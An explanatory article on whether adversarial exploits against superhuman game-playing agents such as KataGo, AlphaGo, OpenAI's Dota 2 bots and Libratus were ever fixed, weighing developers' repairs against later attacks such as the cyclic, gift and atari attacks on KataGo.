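# Were the exploits found in superhuman game agents ever fixed?

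## The agents, their exploits, and what counts as a fix

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses its own moves in games such as chess, Go, poker, StarCraft II or Dota 2. In most of these games the strongest agents have beaten the best humans, and in the others they come close. People have still found ways to beat them, and so have programs trained specifically to do so. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that loses to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

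A win like that relies on an exploit, a way of playing that reliably beats an agent through the agent's own mistakes and not through better play in general. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker, which is a good sign that the attacker relies on an exploit. If it were simply stronger, it would beat the amateurs too. Every exploit uses a blind spot, a kind of position or situation that the agent misjudges. The cyclic attack uses KataGo's best-known blind spot by luring the program into forming a ring of stones whose danger it fails to recognize.

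Whether these exploits were fixed depends on what counts as a fix. KataGo's developer trained it on examples of the cyclic attack until the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Researchers then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. KataGo's training was therefore a fix against the original attacker, but it didn't make KataGo safe from attacks that use rings of stones. The developer of another agent ended its project within days of the public's first real chance to look for exploits.

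### Who could change each agent, and who could still play it

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI first built a bot for one-on-one play, which beat several leading professionals in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against it and were free to win "by any means possible". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes its successor, OpenAI Five, which played the team game with 17 of the 117 heroes and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Only OpenAI could change either bot. In a single announcement, OpenAI (2019) retired OpenAI Five "as a competitor" and opened it to the public for four days.

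AlphaStar is DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player runs an economy and an army in real time and sees only part of what the opponent does. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official server, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. That is extremely good but not clearly superhuman. AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents but could not beat the best player in the world, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Among the researchers quoted there, Jon Dodge called it essentially superhuman, while Dave Churchill thought it was nowhere near world-champion level. Losing about a third of those games fits Churchill's view better. Only DeepMind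 could retrain AlphaStar, and it entered the agent under anonymous accounts, so players could not seek it out for practice. They could study its replays, which DeepMind put online.

The two chess programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are open volunteer projects that anyone can download and play. Stockfish dates from 2008, and its licence lets everyone "read the code, modify it, and contribute back", according to its website. Leela uses a neural network that learned by playing itself. According to its release notes, Stockfish has trained its own networks on Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions, so a blind spot in one engine could plausibly pass to the other.

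Go has one agent of each kind. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that it would play no more events. They released 50 of its games against itself and promised a teaching tool that would show its analysis, but neither lets an outsider try an exploit on AlphaGo. David Wu published KataGo in 2019 as an open-source program. Volunteers help to train it, and the KataGo training site added a strong new network as recently as April 2026. The project also releases its whole training history, so an attacker can choose which version to attack.

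Libratus, a program made by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) classes it among the programs whose method converges, in theory, on perfect play. Brown and Sandholm controlled the program, and no public version is known.

Outsiders can check a repair to KataGo, Stockfish or Leela themselves. The other agents could be repaired only by their owners, and outsiders had at most a few days, if any, to test a repair.

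### Why strong agents keep blind spots

OpenAI's bots, AlphaStar, Leela, AlphaGo and KataGo all learned at least partly through self-play, which means training an agent on games against copies of itself. After each batch of games, the training process adjusts the agent's neural network to make the choices that led to wins more likely. The copies improve together, so the agent always has an opponent of its own strength. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

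The agent learns only from situations its copies produce, and rock-paper-scissors shows why this is a problem. Suppose an agent always plays rock at first. A new version, trained against the old one, learns to play paper and now beats every past version of itself. But it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors, because nothing in its training played scissors. With further training, it switches to scissors and then back to rock. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses the same game to explain this cycle, which researchers call forgetting.

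Ordinary ratings can fail to reveal exploitable weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods in a simplified StarCraft II set-up using Elo, which predicts the score between two players from the gap in their ratings. Plain self-play was rated 1,519, close to the best method's 1,540. But its win rate against the past version of itself that it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods. To address this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that included agents trained solely to expose its flaws.

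In a game the size of Go, the missing strategy is much harder to spot than scissors. Two competent copies of the network will almost never reach certain strange positions, so it trains on few examples of them and has to extrapolate from more common positions. A bad estimate there doesn't affect normal games, so training gives the network no signal to correct it until an opponent reaches those positions on purpose.

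Before each move, a Go or chess program searches through possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is its number of visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. Search helps, but in programs of this type the network chooses which continuations to examine and evaluates the resulting positions, so search can inherit the network's blind spots.

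Timbers and colleagues studied one such case in detail by training their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, and then training an attacker against it. The attacker prolonged games until the board was nearly full and a pass by AlphaZero would end the game in a loss. The network rated passing as so unlikely that the search ignored it until the very end, when the network valued it as a certain win. Further search lowered that estimate, in one instance to 0.23, where 1 is a sure win. By then the search had visited the pass so many times that the program played it anyway. The researchers' best guess is that the program had encountered such boards only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten that passing there loses. The exploit depends on computer scoring rules, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

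### Putting a number on weakness

Exploitability is how much an agent loses, against the best possible opponent, compared with perfect play. Write π for the agent's way of choosing moves, b(π) for the best possible reply to it, v for the agent's average result and V for the result that perfect play guarantees. The shortfall is then

V − v(π, b(π)),

and Timbers and colleagues average it over the players' seats. In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so that V is 0. An agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, since scissors beats it every time. If it plays paper half the time and splits the rest evenly between rock and scissors, constant scissors earns 0.5 − 0.25, and the figure falls to 0.25. Choosing all three at random brings it to zero.

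Calculating exactly how well the best possible attacker would do requires going through the whole tree of possible games. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and infeasible for Libratus's no-limit game, with about 10<sup>160</sup>, or Go, with about 10<sup>170</sup>. In those larger games, if an attacker wins 90% of games, the best possible attacker would win at least that many. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit, because a better attacker may exist.

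Even an exact exploitability figure can be misleading. A chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This is probably the more useful number for judging a repair, since a repair may leave the exploit in place but make it much harder to find.

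### Grades of evidence for a fix

The weakest evidence of a fix is a developer's statement that the exploit has been fixed. Developers know what they changed and may well be right, but outsiders can't verify the statement on its own. Stronger evidence requires a retest, which means playing the exploit, or a new attack, against the changed agent and recording the result.

An old-attack test uses only the exploit already known. Passing it shows that the same exploit no longer works, but this proves less than it seems to, because attacks can stop working for unrelated reasons. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions. The network had changed in the meantime, though nobody had trained it to resist the attack.

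In a new-attack test, the attacker may search for new ways to beat the changed agent. The two tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strategy-game agent sends out its whole army whenever a lone enemy scout appears at its north gate. A player who knows this walks into the empty base and wins 95 games out of 100. The developer then trains the agent on a thousand games with a scout at the north gate, and when the player repeats the attack, he loses all 100 games. But a new attacker, given ten hours to experiment, sends the scout to the east gate and wins 90 games out of 100, because the agent learned only to ignore scouts at the north gate and still leaves its base unguarded when one appears elsewhere.

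A new-attack test means little unless the tester states how much computing power was spent on the adversary (the agent trained to attack), what the adversary could see of the victim (the frozen agent under attack), and how many search visits the victim had. The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained could query the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. The same researchers set three standards for a robust agent: it should make no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computing power to train, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The attack method also matters, because an agent that withstands one method may fail against another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations an agent mishandles instead of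 training an adversary.

The strongest evidence of a fix is a calculated upper bound on exploitability, because it covers every attacker, including those nobody has thought of. Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate one. The theory behind Libratus does not provide one either, because a proof that a method approaches perfect play in the long run does not show how close the finished program came.

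### Patched, retrained, replaced or retired

Accounts of these agents tend to run together four different things that can happen once someone finds an exploit.

The developer may patch the agent with a change aimed at that one weakness. A patch can be a hand-written rule, like the one Wang and colleagues added to stop KataGo from passing too early, or extra training on examples of the attack, known as adversarial training.

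Or the developer may retrain the agent by continuing its general training without targeting a particular exploit, which sometimes removes a weakness as a side effect. Two days after its one-on-one bot first lost to a professional, OpenAI noticed that the newest version was giving up health at the start of each game, apparently to bait its opponent. More self-play fixed this, and in the meantime the team used an older version for the opening.

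A successor may replace the agent. After OpenAI Five's last public game, OpenAI trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch, and it beat OpenAI Five more than 98% of the time. That score doesn't prove that the old weaknesses are gone, because an agent can beat its predecessor and still lose to other opponents, as paper beats rock but loses to scissors. The successor therefore needs to be retested for those weaknesses.

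Finally, the owner may retire the agent, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Retirement doesn't fix any weaknesses left in the last version, and nobody can retest that version unless the owner lets them play it.

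## The view that a blind spot is cheap to fix once found

Some developers have treated an exploit as a small job. After visitors to a tournament found several ways to beat its one-on-one Dota 2 bot, OpenAI wrote that fixing them "would be similar" to a repair it had already made between matches. The argument behind that confidence goes roughly like this:

1. Finding a blind spot is the hard part, because self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find.
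2. Once someone has found it, the developer can turn it into training examples or a hand-written rule.
3. Agents of this kind learn quickly from new examples.
4. The repair therefore costs little compared with building the agent.

KataGo's history supports the claim that blind spots are hard to find. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. Training the attacker that found the cyclic attack took about 2,220 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's own training had taken. OpenAI's bot supports the claim that agents learn quickly, since it went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month. The doubtful part of the view is the step from finding a weakness to removing it from the agent.

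### An unfamiliar purchase in Dota 2

In one-on-one Dota 2, two heroes fight over a single lane and spend the gold they earn on items. OpenAI gave the copies of its bot a few dozen item builds, or sets of items to buy, to use in training. None included an early magic wand, which gathers charges when the enemy casts spells and spends them to heal its owner. On 7 August 2017, the professional player Pajkatt bought one early, baited the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself during it. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never encountered an early wand. It lost that game but won the series 2–1.

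OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the list so that copies of the bot could buy early wands against each other, then continued training. On Wednesday the newest version beat Arteezy, a higher-rated professional, 10–0. Thursday's version beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0, and Friday's beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0. If the change worked, the fix took about two days and needed no redesign.

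There is a small sign that training the bot against early wands worked. Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast its main damage spells, called razes, from where the enemy couldn't see it. The engineers then discovered that a spell cast out of sight gives the enemy no wand charge, a rule of the game they hadn't known about. A bot that trains against early wands has a good reason to learn to do this.

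OpenAI did not report anyone repeating Pajkatt's strategy against a later version, so the only direct evidence of a repair is OpenAI's own statement. The bot's wins don't show that the weakness was fixed, because in the same few days the team also retrained its opening manoeuvre and gave the whole bot more training, and either change could explain the better results. Sumail also played Wednesday's version, which had presumably been trained with the new build, and went 2–1 against it.

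The visitors who played the bot at the same tournament then found three more kinds of exploit:

- **Creep pulling.** The player repeatedly lures the bot's creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers) into chasing him as soon as they appear. Dozens of them end up following him around the map, and the bot eventually loses its tower by attrition.
- **Orb of venom and wind lace.** These two items make the player much faster than the bot at the start, which allows a quick first kill. He then has to use his lead to kill the bot once more.
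- **Early razes.** The player kills the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. Several people rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed this, although the bot had beaten Arteezy, who was rated 10,000.

Fixing the orb of venom exploit would probably have been similar, since it is an item build and OpenAI could have added it to the list. Creep pulling isn't a purchase, so adding an item build to the list wouldn't have made the copies do it. Either a copy would have had to discover the trick by chance during self-play, or an engineer would have had to write an opponent that used it. The early razes take skill, and the bot would have had to learn to dodge them.

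OpenAI reported no fix for any of the three. The team was already working on the five-a-side game, where it thought these tricks would not count as exploits. It conceded that the new bot, which became OpenAI Five, would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". That requires much more than adding a build to a list, and it suggests that OpenAI did not expect repairs of this kind to be enough.

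### AlphaGo after move 78

Lee Sedol had lost the first three games of his five-game match against AlphaGo in March 2016. In the fourth, with his 78th move, he wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo answered badly and lost a game it had been winning. In *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, Hurley (2025) writes that David Silver, the project's lead researcher, cancelled the next day's activities so the team could look for a bug. They found none, and AlphaGo won the last game.

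About three and a half months later, on 29 June, AlphaGo's developer Aja Huang gave a lecture at a computer-games conference in Leiden. Leiden University's news item on the lecture, *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016), does not mention a repair. The evidence for one comes from wineandgolover's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a Go forum thread where another member posted notes on the lecture video. According to those notes, Huang's slide listed two possible causes: the right answer lay too deep in the search, or the network that estimates who is winning had trained on too few similar positions. The slide then read, "Anyway, the problem is fixed in the latest version!" Huang added that the current AlphaGo played correctly after move 78. The note-taker got the impression that the team had mostly just trained it more.

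At best this is an old-attack test on a single position, and outsiders have only Huang's account of the result. It is also unclear whether there was an exploit to fix, because Lee reached that position once and nobody has shown that he or anyone else could reliably steer AlphaGo into similar trouble. An audience member asked how many more holes like this one the network had, but the notes do not give the answer.

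Silver's later account does not fit this view well, because finding AlphaGo's weakness was easier than fixing it. Answering questions online after DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games, Silver wrote that the team knew before the Lee match that AlphaGo suffered from "delusions", in which it misread the board for many moves on end. The team tried many remedies and was tempted to build in more human knowledge of Go. By his account, they finally removed the delusions by using less of it and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from the results of its own games.

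He also wrote that the team "never guided AlphaGo to address specific weaknesses". If AlphaGo did learn to answer move 78, it learned through general retraining rather than a patch built from examples of Lee's move. The general training may well have been worth doing anyway, but the work it took is weak evidence of how much work a targeted repair would take.

Silver reported a firmer result in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. The team had collected 100 positions that produced delusions, and AlphaZero judged all of them correctly by the end of its training. When the team restarted training from new random settings, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. A hundred positions make a much better test than one, but DeepMind already knew about all of them, and AlphaZero was a new agent, not a repaired AlphaGo.

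A public version of AlphaGo would have let outsiders check whether the blind spot had been fixed. According to the American Go E-Journal, when Huang and the professional Fan Hui took questions from American Go players in the summer of 2016, they mostly answered requests for one with "Under discussion". After DeepMind retired the program, Silver ruled out releasing its code because the codebase was too intricate.

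### Libratus's overnight repairs

Poker fits the argument better, because Libratus used its opponents' play to decide what to repair. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. To keep the calculation manageable, Libratus solved a smaller version of the game with only a limited set of bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm (2017) called the resulting strategy the blueprint. In the first two of the four betting rounds, Libratus usually played from this blueprint. If an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in it, Libratus rounded the bet to a nearby amount that was.

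Rounding costs money, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the pot holds $100, the opponent bets $150, and the program treats this as a bet of $100. It thinks that a call risks $100 to win $200, which pays with any hand that wins more than a third of the time. The real call risks $150 to win $250, and needs a hand that wins 37.5% of the time. With a hand that wins 35% of the time and no further betting, the program expects to gain

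0.35 × $200 − 0.65 × $100 = $5,

but on average it gets

0.35 × $250 − 0.65 × $150 = −$10.

An opponent who spots this can keep choosing bet sizes the program misreads. Libratus's blueprint had many more bet sizes than this in the early rounds, which made the errors smaller but didn't eliminate them.

Libratus didn't have this problem in the later rounds, because it worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand during play and included the exact bet. To do this, it had to estimate how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible holding. Brown and Sandholm proved that if those estimates are off by at most Δ, the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy that changes only those later parts of the game. The guarantee takes the strategy for the early rounds as given, so it doesn't cover rounding errors in the blueprint.

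Libratus repaired those errors overnight during its match against four top professionals in January 2017. At the end of each day, it identified the first-round bet sizes that the professionals as a group had used most. It picked several of them, favouring bets that were common and far from any size in the blueprint, and calculated responses to them through the night. In the morning it added every response whose calculation had stabilised enough. Calculating responses to every possible bet size in advance would have been impossible, so Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose which ones to calculate.

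Brown and Sandholm called the fixes "universal" because Libratus mostly calculated how to answer a given bet size against anyone, instead of learning to beat those four people. A program that adapts to one opponent's habits becomes easier for a different opponent to exploit. In one riskier variant, Libratus assumed that the opponent would always use the new size, and it played that strategy only against opponents who did so most of the time. Each fix covered only one bet size, and Libratus still rounded the sizes it had not yet added.

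The evidence that the repairs helped is indirect. Brown and Sandholm used scaled-down poker games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, and found that solving for the opponent's actual bet instead of rounding it cut exploitability by more than a factor of ten. This tested the calculations Libratus made during play, not overnight, but it shows that rounding is a serious weakness and that solving for the actual bet removes most of it.

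Libratus won the match by 147 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand over 120,000 hands. That is a very large margin, but the article doesn't separate the effect of the overnight repairs from that of the rest of the program. It also doesn't identify any bet size that the professionals were reliably winning with before a repair. The repairs closed gaps that might have become exploits, which is useful but easier than stopping an attack that already works.

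### Hand-written remedies in Go

The best-tested easy repair is for the pass attack, the first attack that Wang and colleagues found against KataGo. Training the attacker took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules used in its training, KataGo gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so the attacker wins with the points from its corner.

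The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but only 15% when KataGo searched just eight visits. Simulating KataGo's search raised the attacker's win rate to 88%, but took far more computation.

The researchers wrote the repair themselves because they wanted the next attacker to learn "a more interesting attack", according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. After KataGo finishes its search, their rule prevents it from passing unless its only remaining legal moves are inside its own permanently safe territory. Territory is permanently safe if the opponent could not capture the surrounding stones even by making any number of moves in a row. The rule also stops KataGo from filling in that territory, because a program that may not pass could otherwise destroy its own position. KataGo's code already had a function for finding such territory, which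 made the rule easier to write.

Wang and colleagues then replayed the old attack against the patched program, and the attack lost all 1,000 games. They also measured how much the rule weakened ordinary play. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. The loss is roughly 30 Elo points, which is small for a program so far above human level.

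Researchers also tested this patch against new attacks. An attacker trained from scratch against the patched program never won by the passing trick, but it found the cyclic attack, which works equally well without the patch. A second attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random settings, found a weakness that the patch had created. In Go, a seki is a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched program often has to play there because it isn't allowed to pass. In one position the researchers describe, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. The second attacker learned to set up such positions consistently, but it lost to the unpatched program.

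The rule worked as designed and had almost no downside in ordinary games, but it also gave an attacker a new way to win. A more careful rule might have made an exception for seki if its designers had anticipated that case.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has dealt with several older weaknesses in a similar way. The best known is the ladder, a tactic beginners learn early. One player keeps threatening to capture a group, the other keeps escaping with the only move available, and the chain runs diagonally across the board until it meets an edge or other stones. People can follow a ladder easily because almost every move is forced, but Go programs struggle with it, even with thousands of search visits, because the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Wu wrote a separate routine that solves ladders and gives the network the result along with the board.

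A second routine counts each group's liberties, the empty points next to it, because programs sometimes failed to detect that a very large group was about to run out of liberties and die. The Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening named after the professional Mi Yuting, contains unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind, so Wu added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training.

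Wang and colleagues consider the ladder and Flying Dagger problems solved in KataGo, and the liberty problem mitigated. They rely largely on conversations with Wu, KataGo's developer, and give no win rates from before and after the fixes, so their account is in effect the developer's own. Outsiders can check the ladder fix by setting up a ladder themselves. Such fixes help only the program whose developer makes them, and Wang and colleagues note that other programs still play some Flying Dagger variations poorly.

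AlphaGo Zero shows that a developer can also do without such routines. Silver wrote that it had no special features for ladders and sometimes played one out across the whole board early in training. By the end, it read every ladder that mattered in the games his team had analysed. But its training ran for about 40 days on DeepMind's hardware, and a developer with less computing power would surely prefer to write the routine.

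Ladders, liberties and safe territory suit hand-coded rules because a programmer can compute the right answer exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that such rules don't help with a flaw that nobody knows about, or with one that is too hard to write a rule for. Wu used training examples instead to address the cyclic attack.

### What later wins can prove

Almost all of the evidence that these repairs worked comes from the developers themselves. Only the pass rule has a published retest in which somebody played the old exploit against the changed agent and counted the results. The rule appears to work much better against that old attack than against new ones.

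A defender can reply that the agents later beat very strong players, who should have been able to exploit any serious weakness. The best example is AlphaGo, whose newest version had gone undefeated in 60 games against top professionals, according to Okun's report from the match against Ke Jie in May 2017. By DeepMind's measurements, it could also give the version that played Lee a three-stone head start, although Silver warned that such figures may not carry over to games against humans.

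If the new version had still collapsed and lost in one game out of 20, it would have had only about a 5% chance (0.95<sup>60</sup>) of going unbeaten for 60 games. Collapses like the one after move 78 must therefore have become rare in normal play against professionals.

Strong players' results against an agent are decent evidence that it is strong, but much weaker evidence that a particular exploit has been fixed. An exploit usually takes the agent out of normal play, and strong players mostly try to win by playing well. Sumail lost 6–0 to OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and called it unbeatable, while much weaker players at the same tournament were beating it by dragging its creeps around the map. Go professionals used KataGo for years without discovering that it misjudged rings of stones.

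Libratus fares better than the other agents. Its four opponents shared $120,000 according to how well they did, on top of a guaranteed fee, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses. They had 20 days, against a program that kept changing overnight, and all four lost. Human players are unlikely to search much more thoroughly than that. But finding KataGo's blind spots took a program trained to attack it, and outsiders could not train one against Libratus.

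## The view that a fix stops the known attack but not its variants

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has repaired it against the cyclic attack more than once, and researchers found a new cyclic attack that beat each repaired version they tested. On this view, a repair teaches an agent to counter the attacks it trained on but leaves most of the blind spot in place. Adam Gleave, who managed the research, told Scientific American that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate".

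To establish this view, we need to know not only which repairs failed but also whether the new attacks are variants of the old one, how much effort they took to find, and whether each repair made the next attack harder. Only KataGo has a detailed enough record to check this.

### A ring of stones

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

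The adversary usually begins the cyclic attack by placing a few stones in an area that KataGo will come to control. KataGo surrounds them with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one at a time, while KataGo plays elsewhere. Eventually the adversary captures the whole ring, which is normally large enough to decide the game.

KataGo could easily prevent this by first capturing the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the inside group has three, and they share none. KataGo needs three moves to capture the inside group, so it can safely play elsewhere while the adversary fills five of the ring's liberties. It must then start capturing immediately. If it plays elsewhere once more, the adversary reduces the ring to two liberties and will capture it before KataGo can capture the inside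 group.

KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time because it evaluates the ring as almost impossible to capture. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often didn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. According to Tseng and colleagues, a human amateur would find the right defence almost every time.

### Training the attacker

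The researchers trained the adversary with a modified version of the method that had produced KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The researchers first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo, because an untrained network would lose every game against a strong version and have little to learn from. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary needed about 200 million training steps to win more than 95% of its games against KataGo without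 search, and another 300 million to reliably beat KataGo with 4,096 visits.

The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest 2022 network at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and its network had about 1 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with KataGo's 47 million.

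Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, was one of the amateurs who beat the adversary. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, the adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo.

Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

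### KataGo's repairs from 2022 to 2024

Wu began the repair in mid-December 2022. He changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its games against itself started from a position where the cyclic attack was already under way. He kept the share small to protect its normal play. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

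The original adversary won all 1,000 test games against the 2022 network playing without search. The May 2023 network, also without search, beat the adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the website's page *Early adversarial training*. With 32 visits of search, KataGo won all 50 games. A developer who tested only the old attack would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against repaired networks for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

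By December 2023, KataGo had received about 3.3 times as much of this adversarial training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary that had beaten the May network, and it won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that the repairs had left fewer ways to win, so the adversary had to use a narrower attack.

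They also took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December network in the hope of finding a different attack. It learned the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman.

The gift attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. Without a rule like this, players could capture and recapture forever. The attack works like this:

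1. The adversary prepares a dead group, meaning one that KataGo could capture with correct play.
2. KataGo, for no good reason, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones.
3. The adversary captures them.
4. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary uses the space it has gained to make its dead group safe.

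*Positional adversarial training*, also on the website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206, it repeatedly offered two stones in places where this did no harm. On move 344, it did so beside a dead group at the top of the board, and the group came back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but on move 366 it repeated the mistake on the left side and lost its lead.

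The gift attack isn't a variant of the cyclic attack, because it doesn't involve a ring. It shows that KataGo had another weakness, not that the cyclic repair had failed. The repair probably didn't create this weakness, since Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. More search is a good defence because the trap is only a few moves deep. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

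In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games. The new cyclic positions took effect faster than the first ones had.

Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, starting again from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. After only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It differed mainly in making a bigger, more oblong ring. It also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. KataGo was therefore probably already vulnerable to the bigger ring, and the February repair did not fix this.

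| KataGo network | Further training of the cyclic adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, before repairs | 2,223, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The later rows don't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The adversaries had different starting points and training schedules, and the attack each one found depended largely on luck. Tseng and colleagues think that a long series of practice opponents slowed the adversary trained against the December network, and that it happened to find an attack that was hard to improve. Still, if the repairs had nearly eliminated the blind spot, the last adversary should have needed much more training than it did.

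### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repairs may have been too small, since he used few cyclic positions and mostly waited for other people to find new attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method, iterated adversarial training, in which an adversary and a victim take turns learning to beat each other.

The researchers started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against the adversary levelled off. Then they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary was winning most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.

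In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against that round's adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. With enough search, it generally kept beating earlier adversaries too, probably helped by training data that still included games from every previous round. Forgetting, the problem from rock-paper-scissors, is therefore unlikely to explain what went wrong.

But the ninth adversary, trained against the final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim that used more than 512 visits. All nine adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in what they put inside. The first used a small, safe group, the second a very large one, and the ninth a diamond of four stones. A person who knew how to answer one of these attacks could almost certainly answer them all.

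The researchers also tested the final victim against an attacker that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. They took the early version of the adversary that had led to the gift attack and trained it against the final victim. This time it learned a cyclic attack, which they called the atari attack. In Go, a stone is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari.

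The atari attack gets KataGo to build a long ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner plays on the other and connects the pairs, so the shape is normally strong. Once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects the stones, but this fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

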